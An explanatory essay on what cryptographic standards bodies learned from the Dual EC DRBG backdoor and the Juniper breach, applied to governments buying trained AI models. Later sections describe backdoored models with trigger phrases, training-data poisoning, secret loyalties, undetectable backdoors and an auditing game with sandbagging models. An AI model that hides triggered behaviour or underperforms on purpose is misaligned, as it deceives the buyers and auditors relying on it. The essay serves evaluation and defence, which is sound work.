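# What cryptographic standards bodies learned about trusting submitted designs, and what buyers of AI models can use

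## Why standards bodies and AI buyers rely on designs they did not make

A cryptographic standard is a public document that gives the steps for an operation that protects data, such as encrypting a message, signing a file or producing an unpredictable number. Software companies and chip makers follow it when they build the operation into their products, which lets products from different makers exchange protected data. Standards bodies publish these documents, and the most influential one in cryptography is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

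Standards bodies invent only some of what they standardise. Often they take a submitted design, which here means an algorithm or model that an outside party offers to a body or buyer deciding whether to rely on it. Some submitters have had reason to weaken their designs. Over the past fifty years or so, standards bodies have developed ways to trust a design without trusting its submitter, sometimes after making mistakes. Governments and companies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision, because they rely on models that other organisations trained, and they cannot read those models the way a cryptographer reads a cipher.

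### Where cryptographic standards come from

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), for example, specifies a block cipher, a procedure that uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-size block of data. The cipher arranges 128 bits of data in a four-by-four grid of bytes. It replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways, mixes each column, and combines the result with numbers computed from the key. It performs this sequence 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the key, omitting the column mixing on the last pass. Anyone with the key can reverse the steps. If the design is sound, an attacker without the key can do little better than try keys one by one, and the shortest key AES allows has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

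Two Belgian cryptographers designed this cipher and entered it in an international competition. Bernstein (2014), in *Cryptographic competitions*, counts 15 submissions from 50 cryptographers in that competition, and 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers in a later one for a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. The three standards in NIST's *Announcing Approval of Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, are also based on submissions, each on a different one. IBM researchers and their partners in industry and universities developed two of the three algorithms, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NIST formalizes IBM-developed algorithms in the first published post-quantum cryptography standards*.

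Intelligence agencies also contribute. NIST (2016), describing its own procedures, explains that the law requires it to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. NSA employees may comment on drafts, co-write publications or submit algorithms of their own. NIST commits to crediting the NSA for any algorithm its employees designed, though it cannot always name the individuals, because the law keeps some NSA names secret.

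Once NIST adopts a design, other organisations use it well beyond the systems NIST has authority over. Its core standards bind only US federal systems outside national security, and everyone else follows them by choice. According to NIST, AES became the preferred cipher for securing Wi-Fi networks, a mandatory part of version 1.2 of TLS (the protocol that protects web connections), and part of an international standard. A study NIST announced in 2018 estimated the economic benefit of AES at $250 billion or more over about twenty years.

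Most people who depend on a standard never choose it. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that support for post-quantum encryption among browsers and other clients connecting to the company's network rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. Cloudflare thinks growth in server support probably sped up in 2025 because popular software libraries began enabling the new method by default, which meant that updates by a few maintainers could change a great many websites.

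### Why a submitter might want a weak design

A standard's wide use also makes it worth weakening. An intelligence agency that can break one widely used algorithm can read the traffic of everyone who relies on it, without breaking into each target's computer. NIST acknowledges a possible tension between its mission to spread strong cryptography and the law enforcement and national security missions of other agencies.

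Some cryptographic systems are weakened openly. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, recount how IBM's 1970s design for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES, used 64-bit keys. The NSA asked for 48 bits, and the parties settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the compromise made that search 256 times easier, but anyone could see this and take it into account. In the 1990s, to satisfy US export rules, the international version of the office program Lotus Notes encrypted 24 bits of every 64-bit key so that the NSA could recover them. An outsider still had to search 2⁶⁴ keys, while the NSA had to search only 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer. The developers documented and even advertised this arrangement, although many customers may not have known about it.

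A backdoor, by contrast, is a deliberately hidden weakness or behaviour that only someone with secret knowledge can use. This restriction matters to an agency whose own government uses the same standard, because a flaw that anyone could exploit would expose that government too. The best-known suspected case is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised and whose constants the NSA allegedly chose. Sabotaging a standard still has a drawback for the saboteur, who has to weaken everybody's protection to reach a few targets.

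### Mistake and subversion

In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a free operating system, disabled two lines of code in its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for making keys. According to Schneier and colleagues, affected systems could then produce only 32,767 different key pairs, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. The source code was public, but nobody caught the error for nearly two years. In some versions of Apple's operating systems, one duplicated line made the check on a server's signature succeed every time, so an impostor could pose as any website.

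Both flaws were mistakes, and Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think that anyone planted them. But someone committing subversion, the deliberate insertion of a weakness, could have written exactly the same lines. Schneier and colleagues use "plausible deniability" to mean how easily a weakness, once found, could pass as innocent. They rate the Debian flaw high and Dual EC low, because nobody has an innocent reason to hold the secret that unlocks Dual EC. They also note a tradeoff in the historical cases. A weakness that only its author can exploit is harder to explain away, because it takes careful design and usually more accomplices. One that looks like a mistake is easy to deny, but anybody who finds it can use it.

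Suppliers can also deflect doubts about a weak design with excuses, at least for a while. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for decades. According to Crypto Museum, when people questioned the company's weak algorithms, it usually replied that the algorithm was old and that an improved version would soon appear.

A design can also have a weakness that nobody planted, which later mathematical research reveals. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), discusses a new quantum algorithm from the AI developer Anthropic. The algorithm attacks certain problems of the kind that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards of 2024. It is not a practical threat at present, because attacking those standards with it would take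 vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. However, scaling the standards up would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support.

Even a discovery of this sort cannot prove what a designer knew. IBM and the NSA understood a technique called differential cryptanalysis when they worked on DES, years before academics found it. They used that knowledge to strengthen the cipher, but another submitter could keep such knowledge secret and exploit it. A standards body that waited for proof of bad intent would therefore seldom act. It does better to look for weaknesses whatever their cause, and to give submitters little room to hide one.

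### What a buyer of an AI model receives

Developers train an AI model's behaviour rather than writing it out as a designer writes out a cipher. They start with a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The adjustable numbers in that calculation, called weights, start out random. Training software feeds in text, compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then moves the weight a little in that direction. In the simplest version, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, then train the network further on example answers and on tasks that people or programs score. The largest version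 of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, all set by training rather than chosen by engineers.

AI developers differ in how much they disclose about their models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can do only black-box testing, which means sending inputs and examining the outputs. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights but need not publish the training data or code. Outsiders can then do white-box testing, which also examines the weights and the activity inside the network as it runs. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, come with their architecture, weights, code and training data.

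*AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two forms of deliberate tampering with models. Sabotage degrades what a model can do, while subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The crudest subversion is a political slant, which IAPS thinks ordinary evaluations would catch fairly easily. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular input or condition, such as a certain phrase, triggers it to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. IAPS considers backdoors already feasible. The most serious case it describes is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests, which would need no trigger. IAPS judged that the models it considered were not yet capable enough to scheme in this way, but that models might be in the near future.

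Mistake and subversion are at least as hard to tell apart in AI models as in cryptography. A model that sometimes writes insecure code may have learned to do so from careless programmers' code, or someone may have trained it to do so deliberately. In the Debian case, investigators could find the two disabled lines and see who had disabled them and why, but a trained model has no such lines to find. An honest developer can also submit a subverted model without knowing it. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training R1, and that this let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

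Government already relies heavily on such models. According to IAPS, over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily. An agency selects a model when it picks one for a job, such as summarising intelligence reports. It buys the model when it contracts for access or for a copy to run on its own machines, and it can attach conditions, such as those in the AI clause drafted by the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency. Certification is a formal finding, by a body the buyer relies on, that a product meets stated requirements. For AES, much of this work consists of comparing products with the specification. NIST has a validation programme that does this, and testers can use test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs. No document specifies a language model's correct output for every input, so a certifier must first decide what to require.

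| | Cryptographic algorithm (AES) | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About fifteen pages of specification | Often billions of weights or more |
| Readability | An expert can follow every step | Nobody can yet fully explain the behaviour from the weights |
| Precise definition of security | Yes, though it may not cover every threat | No agreed definition that rules out hidden behaviour |
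| Cost of rebuilding | Low: a programmer can work from the specification | High for large models: a new training run, which normally gives different weights |
| Frequency of change | No technical change since 2001 | Often new versions within months |
| Secrecy of the design | Public; only the key is secret | Weights often secret, training data usually so |

A precise definition of security gives critics a specific claim to test. NIST reviews proposals against a formal statement of their security claims. For a block cipher, the usual claim is that nobody without the key can feasibly tell its output from that of a randomly chosen scrambling, and one workable method of telling them apart refutes the claim. But a definition can still miss the danger. Schneier and colleagues examine one that counts an implementation as safe from surveillance if its output is indistinguishable from that of a trusted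 reference version. Dual EC would pass, because its suspected backdoor is in the reference version. Evaluators of an AI model can count wrong answers or insecure programs, but they have no comparable definition of a model without hidden loyalties.

Critics also benefit when a design stays the same. When NIST (2023) revised the AES document, it changed the wording and layout but not the algorithm, so more than two decades of attempted attacks apply to the same algorithm. An AI developer may replace a model before outsiders have studied it for a year.

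Standards bodies and cryptographers have four main practices for dealing with designs that may hide a weakness. In an open competition, a body issues a public call, publishes the submissions and eliminates candidates over successive rounds while outsiders try to break them. A nothing-up-my-sleeve constant is a fixed number that the designer picks by a simple, public rule, so that readers can see it wasn't chosen to hide a weakness. Independent implementations are programs that people other than the designers write from the published specification, and differences between their outputs expose errors. In a public review after a failure, a body lets outsiders examine its procedures and then changes them. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* describes how NIST did this from 2013 to 2016, after press reports on leaked classified documents had shaken confidence in its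 standards.

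## How a hidden weakness entered a random number standard

The 2013 leaks damaged confidence in NIST mainly because of one algorithm, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC. NIST published it in June 2006 in Special Publication 800-90, a standard that offered four ways of generating random numbers. The NSA had designed Dual EC and supplied the two fixed values, P and Q, on which its security depends. Whoever picks P and Q can choose them so as to be able to predict the generator's output, and nobody else can tell from the values whether this happened.

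### What a random number generator does

Computers need random numbers for encryption keys, which attackers must not be able to guess. They also need random numbers that are not secret, such as nonces. A nonce is a number that two computers use only once, to distinguish one exchange from another, and it is often sent unencrypted.

Computers collect a small amount of true randomness from unpredictable events in the hardware, then use an algorithm to stretch it into as many numbers as they need. The algorithm keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one, and an output from the new state. These steps add no randomness, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output. The step from state to output therefore has to be one-way, meaning easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

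The same generator usually produces both the public numbers and the secret ones. When a browser connects to a website using TLS, the server sends a random value unencrypted and also draws a secret number, from which the two sides derive their encryption key. If an eavesdropper can work out the generator's state from the public value, they can compute the server's secret and the key, and read the whole connection. A longer key would not stop them, because they don't need to attack the cipher.

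### The algorithm and its backdoor

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Adding two points on the curve by a fixed rule gives a third, and nP means n copies of P added together. A computer can calculate nP quickly even when n is enormous. Finding n from P and nP is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody is publicly known to be able to solve it on the curves that NIST recommends.

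The usual version of Dual EC has a 256-bit state s and two public points, P and Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, give the steps as follows, where x(...) means the x-coordinate of a point:

s₁ = x(s₀P), r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P), r₂ = x(s₂Q)

The generator uses P to update its state and Q to turn that state into output. It drops the first 16 bits of each r and releases the other 240 bits (30 bytes).

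Now suppose that someone knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees one 30-byte block of output. They first try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Only about half of the results are x-coordinates of points on the curve, so about 2¹⁵ candidates remain. For the correct candidate, the curve's equation gives the point R = s₁Q, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference in the end. The attacker does not know s₁ and cannot extract it from R, but they can multiply R by d:

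dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. The attacker uses the next few bytes of output to discard the wrong candidates and can then compute all later output.

A very small curve shows the attack at work. The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, modulo 17, has 18 points plus a zero point, so multiples of a point repeat after 19. Let Q = (5, 1). Since kQ and (19 − k)Q have the same x-coordinate, nine entries cover every multiple:

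| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(kQ) | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

Let the secret be d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). Instead of dropping 16 bits, this toy generator releases only the last decimal digit of each r. Starting from s₀ = 7, it runs like this:

- s₁ = x(7P) = x(21Q) = x(2Q) = 6, and r₁ = x(6Q) = 16, so it releases 6.
- s₂ = x(6P) = x(18Q) = x(1Q) = 5, and r₂ = x(5Q) = 9, so it releases 9.
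- s₃ = x(5P) = x(15Q) = x(4Q) = 3, and r₃ = x(3Q) = 10, so it releases 0.

An attacker who sees the first digit, 6, knows that r₁ was 6 or 16, because no coordinate is larger than 16. Multiplying a point with x-coordinate 16 by 3 gives a point with x-coordinate 5, so if r₁ was 16, the next state is 5. If r₁ was 6, the next state is 16. The generator releases 9 from state 5 and 0 from state 16. When the 9 appears, the attacker knows that the state is 5 and can compute the third digit, 0, before the generator releases it.

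Anybody could find d on this curve by writing out the table, but the real curve has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, too many to list. Whoever chooses the points, however, can easily arrange to know d. On the toy curve, a designer could start with P, pick 13 and publish Q = 13P. Since 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19, the designer would know that P = 3Q.

### The missed questions

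Dual EC reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The committee began work on random numbers around 1998 and made little progress for years. Eventually most of the people doing the work were from NIST and the NSA. NIST's John Kelsey, one of the two people credited with writing Special Publication 800-90, was not an expert in elliptic curves. In a draft passage about Dual EC's security, he asked for help from someone with "some actual understanding of these attacks" (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015).

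Several times before 2008, a simple question about the design, usually who had chosen Q and how, could have exposed the problem:

- In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished standard for random number generators, without Dual EC. The United States alone objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement, which included Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published for the main curves. ISO included the algorithm in its 2005 standard. Any member country could have asked where the two points came from.
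- In July 2004 Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented Dual EC at a public NIST workshop. Several NSA employees took part, but none of the workshop documents named a designer. A question from the audience about who had designed it would have led to the NSA.
- In October 2004 Kelsey did ask Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that P was the curve's standard starting point and that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key is the secret that opens the backdoor, just as 13 is in the toy example. Johnson added that Q could have come from a different method, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not free to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not seen why this mattered.
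- In January 2005 two members of the committee from the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described the backdoor and ways to avoid it. They apparently did not report it to the committee. According to Kelsey, the Microsoft cryptographer Niels Ferguson did so later that year. The NSA's answer was that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The committee could have asked for points whose origin outsiders could check.
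- In spring 2006 cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output was slightly biased, like a loaded die, because the generator dropped too few bits. Asking why it dropped only 16, and then dropping many more, would have greatly reduced the bias and made the backdoor impractical. NIST published the standard in June with the bias intact.

Committee members responded only weakly to the 2005 warning, by letting users generate their own P and Q with a method that would prove nobody knew d. In his 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey calls replacing the official points in this way the obvious choice, and says the committee did not do so because at least one company had already built a product with the originals. As far as he knew, nobody ever used the alternative. The standard advised against it, and products needed the NSA's points to pass NIST's validation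 programme. A company that generated its own points to protect its customers would therefore have made its product harder to sell to the US government.

Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at the main American cryptography conference titled *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They described the attack and reported testing it with their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew the secret. They suggested either dropping about half of each output block, which would raise the number of guesses from 2¹⁶ to about 2¹²⁸, or having each user generate a fresh random Q.

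That November the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the finding in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Critics could not provide that evidence, because only someone who had the secret number d could prove that anyone had it. In 2014 NIST told outside reviewers that it had asked whether it thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

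### A revision that repaired the backdoor

Before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, NIST had changed Dual EC in a way that made the backdoor more useful. Before this change, the 2006 version let software mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. When software did this, the next state was x((s₁ ⊕ h)P), where h is a scrambled form of the extra input and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Someone who knew d could still compute x(s₁P) from one block of output, but that was no longer the next state, so the attack failed unless they saw more than 30 bytes from a single request.

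In March 2007 NIST added another state update, s₂ = x(s₁P), at the end of every request, before any new input. Someone who knows d can compute exactly this value. They would still have to guess any extra input, but that is often feasible, and many products used none. The official reason for the change was to protect a number already generated if somebody later stole the state from the computer's memory. According to Bernstein and colleagues, NIST could have done this more simply, and without restoring the backdoor, by mixing in fresh input straight after the output and then updating the state.

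### Disclosure, the RSA contract and withdrawal

Dozens of validated products still included Dual EC after 2007, although most cryptographers regarded it as dead. In September 2013, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The newspaper also said that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, an effort the agency privately called "a challenge in finesse".

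Three months later, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. He attributed this to two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees told him that government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as a security improvement.

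RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to use a random number generator it knew to be flawed, or any project intended to weaken its products. It said that it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that it had relied on NIST to settle the concerns that arose in 2007. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, pointed out that this denial mainly concerns what RSA knew when it signed, and thought RSA was probably telling the truth about that. But RSA's reliance on NIST could explain only why it kept Dual EC as an option after 2007, not why it kept it as the default, because NIST had not recommended any of its four generators as a default. RSA was the only major supplier known to have made Dual EC one.

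The approval that RSA relied on may have depended on early adopters. According to a longer version of the Reuters story, carried by Lincoln Daily News, RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government to win that approval. NIST has also acknowledged that it avoided bigger changes partly because the Defense Department was already using Dual EC.

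In September 2013, NIST told users to stop using Dual EC. It dropped the algorithm from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014. NIST (2015) announced the final revision, also without Dual EC, about nine years after the standard was first published and about eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### What is established about intent

NIST has confirmed that the NSA designed Dual EC. In his 2015 slides, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey adds that NIST credited the NSA's co-authors only in the acknowledgements, and that people had raised both the bias and the possible backdoor while the standard was still in draft. Mathematically, every suitable pair of points on this curve is connected by some number d, so the only open question is whether anyone knows it.

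The claim that the NSA kept d and used it to read people's traffic is an inference. Nobody has published d or shown that a particular interception depended on it. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said that the NSA wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use, that he expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly, and that others were free to use their own points. He also said that no one had generated their own points and carried out the attack in real life.

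George was wrong about the attack. In work first posted a month before he spoke, Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues had put their own points into widely used software and recovered the text of TLS connections (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014). A cluster of 16 processors needed under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and about an hour for another, which revealed only 28 consecutive bytes.

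His account of the points is also hard to reconcile with the validation rule, which penalised anyone who replaced them, and it does not explain why the NSA would forbid Johnson to discuss a safer way of generating Q. An NSA employee later co-wrote a proposal, funded by the Defense Department, to make TLS reveal more random data per connection. The stated reason made little sense to Bernstein and colleagues, but the change would have reduced the attack from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but together with the leaked memos they make a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely one. NIST withdrew its support without waiting for proof. It told Bloomberg, for *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), that it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind the algorithm's security.

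### The Juniper incident

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in 2008. Organisations used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between their sites. According to Bloomberg's sources, Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, but the Defense Department had tied some future contracts to the algorithm, and the company went ahead because NIST had approved it.

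Juniper claimed two safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it fed Dual EC's output into a second, unrelated generator so that outsiders would never see it directly. The second safeguard never worked. The second generator was supposed to run in a loop until a counter reached 32, but the code that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran and the devices sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs about 26 bytes to be feasible, so it depended on this change too. A laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator never ran.

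In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with a different one. They also changed the stored answer to the software's self-test so the test still passed. Juniper shipped official releases containing the intruder's Q for more than three years, until it announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q of their own and decrypted VPN connections using only the recorded traffic.

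Black-box testing could not have revealed the swap, because output from the new Q looks just as random as output from the old one to anyone without the secret. Comparing the code with an earlier release would have revealed it. Juniper had already installed everything a backdoor required, so the intruders could take control of it by changing one constant.

Checkoway and colleagues did not identify the intruders. Bloomberg's sources named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing Juniper's internal investigation. China's foreign ministry said it opposes all cyberattacks, as well as accusations made without conclusive evidence.

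Juniper's first fix restored its original Q. It committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. The original Q protected customers only if nobody knew the matching d, and Juniper has not explained how it generated Q, even after a congressional hearing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether somebody could read its customers' traffic between 2008 and 2012.

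## What a buyer can and cannot find by testing a trained model

A buyer can catch many kinds of bad behaviour by testing an AI model, because its answers are meaningful, unlike the random output of Juniper's devices. But a hidden behaviour may never show up in those tests, and the buyer often has no trusted earlier version of the model to compare it with.

### What could be wrong with a model

Degraded ability and systematic bias are the easiest kinds of tampering to notice, because they affect everyone's answers. IAPS expects ordinary performance benchmarks to expose an attack that makes a model less intelligent or makes it waste computing power.

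A triggered backdoor is much harder to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers train a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. They also include some training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The trained model gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as before. Its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

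A tester with no clue about a backdoor's trigger has no realistic chance of guessing it. If the trigger could be any two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried one every second would need about 79 years to try them all. With three words, it would take about four million years. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a style of writing. IAPS describes backdoors that require two conditions at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that they stay inactive in the developer's own tests.

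A secret loyalty needs no trigger, so testers would have to guess whose interests to ask about and in what situations. Simpler tampering can also lack a trigger. For example, someone might train a coding model to write insecure code for all users, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary error. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that methods that reconstruct a trigger do not apply in such a case.

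### Who could have caused it

The developer has the most opportunity, because it controls the data, the training and the first round of tests, and can delete the evidence afterwards. An insider, such as an employee who prepares training data, could do some of the same things without the company's knowledge. A foreign state could recruit that employee, break into the developer's network, or pressure a developer in its own country. In an IAPS scenario set in 2028, Chinese operatives break into an American AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned text that passes the filters. IAPS also lists terrorist organisations and AI agents acting against their developers' wishes as possible culprits.

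Dual EC was very probably an American backdoor, and the Defense Department reportedly tied contracts to it. A buying government could likewise ask a supplier for a model that favours a particular official or quietly works against some of its users. The agency's own testers might then have orders not to look for this, which is one reason it matters who does the testing.

Someone with no access to the developer can tamper with a model by publishing text that the developer later collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.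 100 documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them, and an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have had less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

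However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training that developers normally use to make a language model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Implanting more complicated behaviour might also take more poisoned documents. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and many models in use are far larger, although IAPS takes the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size.

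### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

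Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h* a backdoored one, each with output +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". Someone with the key can turn any input x into a nearly identical input x* such that

h*(x*) = −h*(x)

Now let D be any test that a computer can finish in a feasible amount of time, and that outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

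|Pr[D(h*) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, the test accuses backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones, so its verdict is worthless. Cryptographers define the security of a block cipher in much the same way.

The theorem covers every classifier when the tester has only black-box access. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online security already relies on. Even a tester who could query both the original model and the backdoored version could not feasibly find a single input on which they differ. A tester who had seen some of the altered inputs still could not produce a new one.

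Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers with white-box access in two simple types of network, each with one layer between input and output. These testers may examine all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest trainer tampers with those random numbers. This result needs stronger assumptions. For one type of network, it relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which belong to the same broad family as those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For the other, it relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points, all connected to each other, in a large random graph.

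The theorem does not settle the question for language models. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that the lattice-based white-box proof covers simple networks whose first layer of random weights stays fixed. Modern networks have many layers and adjust all of them during training, which might erase anything hidden in the starting values. Quanta called extending the proof to such networks the big open question. The black-box result applies to networks of any size, but a tester who can look inside the model may be able to tell that something is wrong, even without working out the key.

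The theorem also concerns a very careful trainer who controls the whole process. Someone who plants text on public websites has much less control and may leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made by poisoning data would probably not meet their white-box definition. So the theorem is compatible with scanners that find many real backdoors. But it means that a certifier who runs only black-box tests, however many, cannot guarantee that an untrusted supplier's classifier has no backdoor.

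A buyer could instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. One of the theorem's authors, Or Zamir, compares this to using hand sanitiser without knowing whether your hands are dirty. One method adds random noise to each input to try to disrupt the attacker's small alterations. It works only if the buyer knows roughly how large those alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless. Training the model a little further may not help, because the black-box type of backdoor can survive it.

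### How auditors did in a blind test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, led an experiment to see how well auditors do against a determined opponent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used models that sandbag, meaning they hide how capable they are. A dishonest developer might want a dangerous model to sandbag so that it passes a safety test. The models resembled backdoored ones because they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password.

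A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The red team could give any of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless one was, and it had to back its accusations with evidence that others could follow. An earlier blind audit by other researchers had not included harmless models designed to mislead.

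The results depended heavily on what the auditors could do:

| Access | Success with the sandbagging models | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and varying the prompts | Mostly worked in an easy practice round, but not in the final one | The red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine |
| Measuring activity inside the network | Gave correct warnings about one model on many tasks | The odd habits of harmless models caused false alarms |
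| Training the model on a correct answer | Restored the full ability of both models | Some harmless models improved too |

In the first phase of the final round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labeling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling every model as sandbagging.

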